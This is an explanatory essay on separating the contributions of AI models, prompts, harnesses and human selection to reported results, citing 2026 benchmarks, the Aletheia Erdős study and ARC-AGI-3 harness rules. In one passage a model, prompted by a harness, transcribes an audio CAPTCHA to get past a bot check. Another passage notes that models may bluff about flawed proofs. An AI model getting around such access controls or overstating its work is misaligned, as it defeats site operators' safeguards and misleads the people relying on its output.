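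Even the 48% is a share of an improvement, so it doesn't mean that people's prompts supplied half of each picture. The prompts written for DALL-E 2 already described the target, and neither model could have copied it without a prompt. The logo result has a different weakness. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 nano, decided which of two logos better satisfied the brief. If someone used a longer prompt to get the particular logo they had in mind, this comparison couldn't measure whether they got it.

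A third group in each experiment used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without telling the person. The rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3 when people were copying a picture and made no clear difference to the logos. An evaluator therefore needs a record of both the prompt the person typed and the prompt that reached the model.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, tested combinations of prompts and models on a larger scale, with text. They gave 12 models 10 differently worded requests for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each combination 100 times. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas. Differences between models explained 41% of the variation in originality, differences between prompts 36%, and particular pairings of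 model and prompt 12%. The remaining 11% was variation between runs of the same model on the same prompt. Prompts explained only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas, and run-to-run variation accounted for 34%.

These percentages depend on which models and prompts were tested, so the 36% isn't a general figure for how much credit prompts deserve. Four of the ten prompts were small changes to the basic request, such as a rewording or some spelling mistakes. With only changes like those, the prompts' share would probably have been much lower, and with 12 nearly identical models it would have been higher. The run-to-run variation is more useful to evaluators, because it shows how easily someone who runs each version once could mistake luck for the effect of a prompt.

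### Who decided what to make

Jahani and colleagues fixed the goal in advance, but in ordinary use the goal often develops during the conversation. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built a tool called CoTrace to find out who shaped the goal. CoTrace uses language models to split a conversation into small actions and to extract the requirements the finished work has to meet, each specific enough to check with a yes or no. It then scores how strongly each action influenced each requirement, from 1 to 5, and adds up the scores for the person and for the AI.

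Suppose a chatbot helping with an itinerary asks whether the traveller wants any breaks, and the traveller replies that there must be a rest stop after lunch. The traveller gets 5 points for stating the requirement. If CoTrace scores the chatbot's question as an indirect influence worth 2 points, the chatbot gets 2 of the 7 points for this requirement, or 29%. Counting only who wrote the requirement would have given the chatbot nothing.

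Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models contributed 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, and 96% to 99% of the work of carrying out the tasks. As in the espionage campaign, people had most of the control and the AI produced most of the content.

The models rarely set the overall objective but contributed more of the specific requirements, especially technical ones. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. In a follow-up study of ten people, one participant looked at the CoTrace analysis of their own conversation and agreed with the final result, but said "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

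The 11% to 26% may be too low. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had stated and found that the model most often influenced these requirements by producing something, such as a draft, that made the user think of a change. CoTrace classes drafting as carrying out the work, so it may count some of that influence as work done rather than as shaping the requirements. The scores also come from AI judges, although manual checks found them more than 90% accurate.

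CoTrace has a bigger problem with autonomous agents, because it counts only requirements that somebody states. In simulations, assistants that had to send a message before using any tool introduced 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for assistants that could act without one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the freer agents took less initiative in shaping goals. But CoTrace can't record the decision an agent makes when it silently picks a database. This is a serious gap for measuring autonomy, since the most independent agents may explain their decisions the least.

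The wording of prompts had an even larger effect. In another set of simulations, with AI models playing the users, the assistant introduced 30.65% of the requirements under normal conditions and 69.64% when the simulated users were encouraged to be vague. The assistants were the same models in both conditions, so a high share of requirements from the AI can reflect vague prompts as easily as a capable AI. The number of requirements in a session had practically no correlation with the quality of the output.

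### The graded-hint test

None of these measures shows whether the AI needed a particular idea from its prompt. The direct way to find out is to remove that idea from the prompt and run the AI again (an ablation).

Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, ran two models on 255 puzzles from a website where puzzle writers often add their own hints, first with the hints and then without. On the puzzles that had hints, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 55.3% to 44.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 50.0% to 35.0%. Nearly all of the drop came from puzzles with two or more hints.

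The puzzles without hints served as a control, since their prompts were identical both times. Their success rates moved by at most 1.4 points, but out of more than 200 puzzles, between 9 and 13 changed from right to wrong and a similar number changed the other way. Only about 40 puzzles had hints, so the losses amount to four puzzles for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for Claude Opus 5.5. With numbers this small, the direction of the change is believable but its exact size is not.

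An evaluator can also vary how much help the AI gets. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave models part of a worked solution, increasing the share shown by a tenth at a time. The solutions were first reworded to remove the final answer. One version showed the beginning of the solution and cut off the rest. Another showed the whole solution with a random selection of words hidden. Average accuracy rose smoothly in both, but showing the beginning helped little until most of the solution was visible, while uncovering random words helped steadily. The same fraction of a solution can therefore help by very different amounts, depending on how it is revealed.

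Their results also let us express help in terms of model size. On a set of school mathematics problems, one family of models scored close to zero until training used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with about a thousandth of that computation already scored above 7%. The smooth curves are averages over many problems, so they don't conflict with the erratic results for single problems in *Hint Tuning*.

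For a single result, such as a proof that somebody obtained with a long prompt, a graded-hint test could go as follows:

1. Divide the prompt into the statement of the task and the separate ideas for solving it. The salon's cancellation rule belongs to the task, because a program without it would be a different program. A suggested algorithm is an idea for solving it.
2. Run the full prompt at least 20 times, with the same model, harness and budget throughout. Then remove one idea, run the prompt 20 times again, and repeat for each of the other ideas.
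3. Run the task statement alone, and then the statement with each idea added back by itself.
4. Where an idea turns out to matter, replace it with weaker versions. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a ready-made scale for this: the first level names the key concept, the second gives more direction on the method, and the third gives detailed guidance but leaves the AI to finish the solution.

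The table continues the invented example of the 6,000-bit proof. The prompt now contains the substitution, a lemma, and a page of instructions about notation and layout.

| Prompt | Successes in 20 runs | Information share of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 13 | |
| Without the substitution | 1 | 1% |
| Without the lemma | 12 | 7% |
| Without the notation and layout | 13 | 25% |
| Problem statement and substitution only | 12 | |
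| Problem statement only | 0 | |

The AI needed the substitution, but the notation page made no difference despite having 25 times the information share. The one-run difference for the lemma could easily be chance. The AI might also sometimes succeed alone despite the zero in the last row, since an AI with a true success rate of 14% would fail 20 times in a row in about one of every 20 tests.

The test needs its third step because one idea in a prompt can make up for the absence of another. If the prompt had contained two different hints that pointed to the substitution, removing either one alone would have changed nothing, and an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the AI needed neither. The weaker versions in the fourth step show how much of the idea a person had to supply. If the AI succeeds after being told only to look for a substitution, it found the right one itself.

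The test works only if the AI has not already seen the answer. Once a proof is public, the evaluator needs a version of the model from before publication and has to block its web access. The test also can't remove help that is not in the prompt, such as a person choosing this problem because it looked solvable.

Cost is the other limit. Testing a prompt with five ideas takes 140 runs, 20 each for the full prompt, the bare statement and the five versions with one idea missing. Adamczewski and Bloom budgeted $300 for each Erdős problem, and at that price per run the test would cost $42,000. Adding the ideas back one at a time would raise the total to $72,000. An evaluator with less money could start with the full prompt and the bare statement, which would take 40 runs and cost $12,000, and test the separate ideas only if the two results differ.

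## How much came from the software built around the model?

The graded-hint test keeps the harness the same in every run, so it can't measure what the harness contributed. To measure that, an evaluator has to keep the model and prompt fixed and change the harness.

### Inside one run of Aletheia

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. After a person enters a problem, a generator writes a candidate solution, a verifier checks it for errors, and a reviser fixes them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a limit that people set in advance. All three parts use the same underlying model with different instructions. They write ordinary mathematical prose instead of Lean, a formal language in which software can check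 proofs, so the verifier can approve a wrong proof.

Feng and colleagues found that the model recognised flaws it had missed while writing a solution when the harness separated the finished solution from the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning can make a wrong answer look well supported.

The harness also provides tools. Google Search and web browsing greatly reduced the number of invented references, but only after Google had trained the model extensively to use these tools, so that gain came from both the model and the harness. Being able to run Python code made little difference.

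### The same model without Aletheia

Aletheia correctly answered 13 of the 700 Erdős problems that Google DeepMind gave it in December 2025. Feng and colleagues then gave the same 13 prompts to Gemini Deep Think, a plainer agent with the same base model. Deep Think solved 8 of them, using about twice as much computation per problem.

This comparison favours Aletheia, because the 13 problems were on the list only because Aletheia had solved them. If Aletheia had a 62% chance of solving each one in any given run, a second run would also be expected to solve about 8. Feng and colleagues don't report such a rerun, but another of their tests suggests that Aletheia's results vary between runs. They ran it twice, with different base models, on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems. It solved six at least once but only three both times. Deep Think might also have solved some of the 687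 Erdős problems that Aletheia didn't.

Four of Deep Think's five failures were on problems for which Aletheia had found a solution already in the literature. Deep Think solved only one of the five problems of this kind, but seven of the other eight. Thirteen problems are too few to be sure, but Aletheia's advantage here may have been mostly in finding published results.

Feng and colleagues also tested Deep Think on the prompts behind five research papers to which Aletheia had contributed, this time with similar total computation. Deep Think succeeded on three, although one of its results was weaker than Aletheia's and one exchange was too messy to repeat exactly. It failed on all three prompts for the only paper whose mathematics Aletheia had produced without human intervention. These cases have the same selection bias.

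Better evidence comes from 30 olympiad-style problems that Google had chosen beforehand. Without any tools, Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think scored with the same base model at any level of computation tested. So the cycle of checking and revising seems to help. But the gain is measured against another agent, not the model alone, because Deep Think has its own way of exploring several ideas in parallel.

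### One model in several harnesses

Software agents allow broader comparisons, because many harnesses can run many models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four general-purpose harnesses, plus two pairings of a model with its own company's harness. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four other models in each of four harnesses and ran every task four times. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) contains a similar comparison on long office-style tasks in several languages. The table gives the lowest and highest score for some of the models.

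| Benchmark | Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 (command-line tasks) | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% in Pi | 57.1% in OpenHands | Li and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% in OpenHands | 60.3% in Pi | Li and colleagues |
| SWE-bench-45 (software repair) | MiniMax M3 | 30.6% in Codex CLI | 62.8% in OpenCode | Zhang and colleagues |
| LOCA-Bench (long-context planning) | MiniMax M3 | 12.7% in Pi | 87.0% in Codex CLI | Zhang and colleagues |
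| PolyWorkBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% in Codex | 92.3% in Claude Code | *PolyWorkBench* |
| PolyWorkBench | GLM-5.1 | 78.1% in Codex | 79.0% in Hermes | *PolyWorkBench* |

Claude Opus 5 scored 27 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4 with the Pi harness than with OpenHands, while GPT-6 Astra scored 11 points higher, so which of the two models does better depends on the harness. Of the four harnesses tried with MiniMax M3, Codex CLI gave the worst results on software repair and by far the best on long-context planning. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried seven harnesses with ten models in *Harness-Bench* and found that none was best for all ten.

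Small design choices in a harness can cause large differences in results. Li and colleagues describe a task in which the model Kimi K3 had to edit an image. In two harnesses, it mistakenly ran a command that left the image editor waiting forever. One harness, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and Kimi then found the cause and completed the task. The other, Pi, has no default time limit, so the command hung until the task's 40-minute deadline. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most of its commands in Pi, which may partly explain why Pi suits it.

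Some of these differences are noise. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, and with 63 tasks the margin of error on a difference between two harnesses is about 17 points. Claude's fall is well outside that margin, but GPT-6 Astra's rise is within it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point swing for GPT-4o on 15 customer-service tasks, where chance alone could move a score by 13 points.

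Other comparisons found little effect. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models attempted 36 AI research and development tasks under three harness settings. When scored on the best of three attempts, no model's score changed by more than 3.5 points between settings, and the ranking of the models never changed. Harness effects are evidently large for some tasks and models and negligible for others, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction to every result.

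### Why a harness has no single value

Suppose an evaluator tests an older and a newer model, each with and without the same harness.

| | Plain | With the harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Newer model | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 30 points | 15 points | |

The harness adds 25 percentage points to the older model's success rate and 10 to the newer one's. Its effect also differs between the models when measured as a ratio or by failures eliminated. It multiplies the older model's success rate by 2.25 and the newer one's by 1.2, and it eliminates 31% of the older model's failures and 20% of the newer one's.

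A company gains 40 points by switching from the older model without the harness to the newer model with it. The harness accounts for 25 of those points, or 63%, if the company adds it first, but only 10, or 25%, if the company changes the model first. The Shapley value is the average of the harness's gains in the two orders, 17.5 points or 44%, but no experiment produced a gain of 17.5 points.

The gain shrinks in this example because the newer model can already do some of what the harness does, such as checking its work. Published scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, show a similar pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores that range across harnesses from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. These scores come from different teams, so the comparison is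 rough. The gain also doesn't always shrink with newer models. In *PolyWorkBench*, the spread across harnesses was 18.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22.5 for its successor.

### The rules of ARC-AGI-3

Benchmark organisers have to decide which harnesses to allow. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that models will be officially scored without a harness. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, although some software still had to relay the moves and carry each reply into the next turn. The best model at launch scored 0.5%.

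The Foundation wanted to exclude harnesses built with knowledge of particular games and harnesses given strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. It said that the benchmark was not meant to measure "the amount of human intelligence" in a specialised system's design. As evidence it cited a harness from researchers at Duke, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Neither game is among the three that the Foundation says the researchers started from, so the result shows that a strategy can work on one unfamiliar game and fail completely on another.

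The minimal setup itself had a large effect on the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

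ARC Prize now reports two scores and labels the harness used for each. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model keep notes. The Provider Adapter adds the company's own methods of preserving reasoning and summarising history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the 99.9% score.

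The adapter also helped OpenAI's model more at the low reasoning setting, where it added 80 points, than at the maximum setting, where it added 36. At the low setting, the model scored 17.5% with the Standard harness. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

The Standard score lets readers compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get. Neither score measures the model by itself, because a model can't play a game without software to pass it the screen and carry out its moves.

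### A harness built for Pokémon

A person can put much more help into a harness by building it around one task. In March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game *Pokémon Blue*. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini read the game's screen poorly, so the harness took information from the game's memory and turned it into text. When Zhang removed the images, Gemini played about as well as before. The harness also let Gemini call on two copies of itself with special instructions, one for finding routes and one for the game's boulder puzzles.

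Zhang changed the harness during the first run as Gemini ran into problems, and that run took 813 hours. He then stopped changing the harness and started again with a slightly newer version of Gemini, which finished in 406.5 hours. The improvement can't be credited to the harness alone, because the model had changed too, and luck and route affect the time of any single playthrough.

People compared the stream of Gemini playing Pokémon with a similar one of Claude. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out that Gemini got more detailed text labels and a text map. It quotes Zhang's defence that he improved Gemini's general reasoning and gave no walkthroughs. He admitted coming close once, when he told Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He also asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

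Later models needed less of this software. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, whereas earlier Claude models had needed a complex helper harness. But in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze objects that Anthropic called its harness "minimal" without publishing the code or defining the word.

### When a harness counts as human help

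Human scaffolding is help towards a particular outcome, which suggests a rule based on timing. Software that people finished before they saw the tasks counts as part of the system. Changes they make after seeing the tasks, or the AI's attempts at them, count as human scaffolding.

The rule exists because people can build the answer to a problem into software only if they have seen the problem. To show that they can then build in as much as they like, the ARC Prize Foundation released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

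The rule works well for the Pokémon runs if the relevant date is when the developer saw the task, not when the run started. Zhang spent the first run adapting the harness to the game. The harness then stayed fixed throughout the second run of the same game, and Google called that run "fully autonomous". The boulder-puzzle helper is still human scaffolding in both runs.

OpenAI's two settings are harder to classify. Staff turned them on after studying failed games, so on a strict reading they count as human scaffolding. But the settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI already used them in ChatGPT and Codex. After seeing the results, the staff chose a different existing harness, which is a small human contribution. It would have been larger if they had tried fifty harnesses and published the best score.

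When a harness's history is unclear, an evaluator can test it on new tasks of the same kind. The harness has a general benefit if the gain persists, but it probably gave help specific to the original tasks if the gain disappears.

The rule can also be too lenient. Someone who has never seen a private ARC-AGI-3 game can still know that the games hide their rules and use a 64 by 64 grid, and can write a strategy for exploring such grids, which ARC Prize counts as overfitting. Aletheia's harness is also specialised, for mathematics, but that is acceptable because its results are meant to show whether an AI system can prove theorems. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to show whether a model can handle unfamiliar problems in general, and a harness built for grid games would undermine that test.

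A more basic objection is that even general harnesses contain human strategy. People, not Gemini, decided that Aletheia would write, check and revise. Feng and colleagues mention that a hand-built harness of this type raised GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A harness can also do a person's job during the run. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out bots, and asked the user to complete it. In two harnesses, the run ended there. The openJiuwen harness automatically replied that the model should continue with the original task, which would have been an intervention if a person had typed it. After two such replies, the model transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA and got through.

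The objection is correct about where the strategy came from, but it would apply equally to training. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step. Outside researchers first used it as an external technique with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. If general harnesses counted as human help, a company could make its AI count as more autonomous just by moving the same strategy from the harness into the model. It is more consistent to treat the model and its general harness as one system and reserve "human scaffolding" for help with the task at hand.

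The system's autonomy is therefore separate from the model's. GPT-6 Astra got past the CAPTCHA without human help inside openJiuwen but not inside Pi, so a claim of autonomy has to specify the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that benchmark scores must do the same. In one of its examples, Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on a software-repair benchmark when it moved from a public harness to one from its developer, xAI.

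Some harnesses now let the AI write part of the software. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that could run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. These programs are part of the model's work because it wrote them during the task. If somebody saved them and supplied them at the start of another attempt at the same game, they would become human scaffolding, even though the model had written them.

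## How much came from choosing among attempts?

Aletheia's harness discards many of its failed attempts, but people often make the final choice of what to show. An unreliable AI can look impressive if it makes enough attempts and someone publishes only the best one.

### From 2% to 64%

Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of proving a certain theorem each time it tries, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Evaluators call the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds *pass@k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

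$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

In practice nobody knows $p$. Evaluators instead make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the number of successes $c$, and calculate

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$, also written $C(n,k)$, is the number of different groups of $k$ attempts among the $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the proportion of groups with no success. With 4 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate of pass@50 is 69%. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the first formula is simpler and gives 64%, but estimates made that way are too low on average. The estimator above is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats of the experiment equals the true pass@k.

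Evaluators have to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because they can't calculate it from the average success rate on a benchmark. An AI that always solves 2 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 98 has an average success rate of 2%, but with 50 attempts at each problem it wouldn't solve any more of them.

Pass@k is the success rate of an AI whose attempts go to a perfect judge. Someone who picked one of the 50 proofs at random would still have a correct one only 2% of the time. The other 62 percentage points are the counterfactual contribution of whoever recognises the good attempt. (Like the 40 points in the bug-fixing example, they are a joint gain.)

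Choosing one of 50 attempts supplies at most $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits, which is less than 0.1% of a proof that carries 6,000 bits. Like the one-sentence hint, selection can supply a tiny share of the information and still make success much more likely. Choosing among $k$ attempts can make success at most $k$ times more likely, and in this example it makes a correct proof about 32 times more likely. A small choice may also matter in copyright law, which can protect an original selection or arrangement.

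The information a person supplies by choosing among attempts adds up with each choice. If a person picks the best of 50 partial proofs, has the AI continue from it 50 times, and makes four such choices in all, the choices can supply up to 22.6 bits. That is more than the 19-bit hint that raised a one-in-a-million chance to 60%, even though the person wrote no mathematics.

### Who recognises the good attempt?

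If the AI selects its own best attempt, the gain from selection belongs to the AI system. Suppose the AI's verifier approves every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones, and the AI submits one of the approved proofs at random. It will submit a correct proof 28.2% of the time, compared with 2% if it picked at random from all its attempts. If a mathematician who never made mistakes chose the proof instead, the success rate would rise to 63.6%. The AI's own checking adds 26.2 percentage points, and the mathematician adds another 35.4. An evaluator who reported only the 63.6% would credit the AI with the mathematician's judgement.

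How well an AI selects among its attempts also depends on how hard the task is. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the 30 olympiad-style problems and scored 96% on those. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and just over 82% of those solutions were correct. On the Erdős problems, where it used an older and weaker base model, only 31.5% of the solutions that people could grade were correct under at least one reading of the question.

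An automatic checker such as Lean makes no such mistakes about whether a proof follows from its assumptions. If the AI writes 50 proofs in Lean and the checker picks out a valid one, the 64% is the system's own success rate, provided the formal statement is right. The checker existed before the task, so it counts as part of the harness. But people have translated only a tiny proportion of research mathematics into Lean, which leaves an AI with fewer known results to use, as *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) points out.

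On some tasks, a user without expertise can tell whether an attempt succeeded. An attacker can see whether a program broke into a computer, and so can benefit from all 50 attempts, although the failures may alert the defenders. Pass@k is therefore a sensible measure for evaluators who worry about cyberattacks, but for a proof in ordinary prose it overstates what a user without an expert would get.

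When a person picks the best of several attempts, the number of attempts limits how much the choice can raise the success rate. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its answers to the FirstProof problems were "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". If "a few" meant three, selection could at most have tripled the success rate on those problems.

### From 700 Erdős problems to four new answers

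The Erdős study gives an unusually full account of selection. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website then marked as open. Including all of them removed one kind of curation, picking problems that looked easy.

| Stage | Who decided | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | Bloom's website | 700 |
| Potentially correct solutions | Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
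| Solutions clear enough to grade | Mathematicians | 200 |
| Technically correct solutions | Mathematicians | 63 |
| Solutions to the intended question | Specialists | 13 |
| Solutions at least partly new | Specialists, including outside experts | 4 |

Most of the first human graders were not specialists in the relevant areas. They worked quickly, at some risk of misjudging a solution, and chose 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists to check carefully. The specialists consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new. Of the 212 solutions, 12 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Across the whole study, the mathematicians found 137 of the other 200 to be fundamentally flawed.

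Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, leaving 13 that answered the intended one. Some of the problem statements contained errors or omissions, which often made the problems trivial. More often, Aletheia misread a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions used on Bloom's website. Adding those definitions to the prompts might have corrected some of these attempts, so the count of 13 partly reflects how little human scaffolding the AI had.

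Errors in a problem's statement could be hard to find. Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75 as the website stated it, and the solution was not trivial. The website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts established that the wording in that paper was flawed.

The 13 solutions to the intended questions divide as follows:

- Four were new. Two of them (Problems 652 and 1051) were complete solutions, and two (654 and 1040) each answered one part of a problem.
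- Four were rediscoveries. Aletheia found a correct solution, and people later found an earlier one in the literature.
- Five were literature finds, in which Aletheia identified a published solution that the website had missed.

This division comes from the March 2026 version of Feng and colleagues' account of Aletheia. The first version of the Erdős study counted five new solutions and three rediscoveries, and the team had earlier counted as many as nine new solutions. The count fell because people kept finding earlier work, not because they found mistakes in the proofs. To separate rediscoveries from literature finds, the team also checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had copied a published proof. The team couldn't rule out from the logs that the model had learned a proof in training.

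The experts spent longer deciding whether solutions were new and answered the intended question than checking the mathematics. They did not supply the central arguments, so by the content measure all four new solutions are the AI's work. But a solution picked at random from the 200 gradable ones would have had only a 2% chance of being new, and without the experts nobody would have known which four were usable.

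Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but this doesn't measure how often Aletheia can prove open conjectures. Five of the 13 were successful searches, not new proofs. Some of the 700 statements were faulty, and the human graders looked only at the 212 solutions Aletheia had approved, so they would have missed any correct ones that its verifier rejected. Dividing 13 by 200 gives 6.5%, a more practical estimate of how often a mathematician who reads an approved solution will find something useful. Feng and colleagues argue that claims about AI accelerating science usually count the successes and omit the hours people spend on everything else.

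### Choosing the tasks

People can also make an AI look more capable by reporting only its successes. Three of the research papers to which Aletheia contributed, including the one whose mathematics it produced without human intervention, grew out of a wider set of tests on research-level problems. Feng and colleagues write that the AI made no progress by itself on most of those problems, and that finding the successes may take a good intuition for what an AI can do. So even when people did not intervene in the mathematics, they helped select the problem that became the subject of a paper.

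This selection can also happen across many people who each try only once. Suppose 1,000 people each give a chatbot one prompt about a different open problem, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them will succeed, and that person can truthfully say that it took a single prompt. Stories such as Price's should therefore be treated with caution, because nobody counted the other subscribers who tried and failed.

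OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI says it had given the model about 4,000 problems, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI therefore chose to publish the model's work on about 9% of the problems. Dividing 722 manuscripts by 4,000 problems would give 18%, which is misleading because many problems have more than one manuscript.

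OpenAI released the manuscripts before the selection was finished, which left readers to do part of the work of recognising good attempts. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Liu reports that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release and that OpenAI revised 14 within days. OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu helped to develop, found mistakes in 11 of the manuscripts, all of which OpenAI's model had missed.

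*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. If so, people did little to steer the AI towards those results. But a result can come from a single prompt even if someone sent that prompt 50 times and kept the best answer, so the number of attempts per problem also matters.

Selection also affects how much computation a result appears to take. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation behind an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If that figure covers only successful runs, and each of the 4,000 problems took about as long, the total was about 32 hours for each of the 372 problems with something to publish.

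OpenAI published statistics on the attempted problems alongside the October manuscripts, but its announcement of ten major results two months earlier was less informative. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. He took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem, but his objection holds either way. If the model attempted only those ten problems, it solved all of them at an average of $200 each. If it also failed on 90 others at the same average cost, it solved 10% of the problems it attempted, and each solution cost $2,000.

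The same difficulty arises when people select whole papers. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI tested whether papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system could pass peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The system wrote the papers, but staff chose the three they thought best from a larger number, with some allowance for variety. Reviewers scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers. The success rate of one in three applies only to the papers staff selected, and the rate for everything the system wrote was probably lower.

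### What to disclose

Readers can judge the effect of selection only if whoever publishes the result discloses four things:

1. How many tasks the AI attempted, including the failures, and how people chose them.
2. How many attempts the AI made at each task, and what all of them cost together.
3. Who or what selected at each stage, and how many candidates they chose from.
4. What rule they used, and whether they fixed it before they saw the outputs.

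The fourth item matters because a rule that people invent afterwards can fit whatever the AI happened to do well. Google DeepMind wrote the filtering prompt for Aletheia's FirstProof answers in advance and published it, so that part of the selection counts as the system's work. By contrast, a selection described as "We chose the most interesting results" is a human contribution that nobody else can repeat.

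If nobody counted the attempts, an evaluator can still estimate how much selection there was by rerunning the original prompt, say 20 times, on the same version of the model. Twelve successes would mean that the published result needed little luck or selection. If all 20 runs fail, the result was probably a rare success that somebody noticed, or the AI had help that isn't in the prompt.

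## How much came from help along the way and from editing?

People also help an AI by intervening after it has started work. These interventions are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of how much they helped, because a single message can contain the key idea of a proof, while ten messages that say "continue" may only let the AI keep working.

The count is also easy to manipulate. Five hints count as five interventions if the person sends them separately, one if they are all in one message, and none if they are in the opening prompt.

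### Sorting messages by content

An evaluator can instead code each message by what it contains. The five codes below are ordered roughly from least help to most.

| Code | What the person supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Leave to carry on, with no information about the problem | "Continue." |
| Retry | A verdict that the last attempt failed | "That isn't right. Try again." |
| Error report | Where or how the attempt fails | "Step 4 breaks down when n is even." |
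| Direction | An approach to take or to drop | "Try induction on the number of edges." |
| Partial solution | A piece of the answer | A lemma with its proof, or a corrected function |

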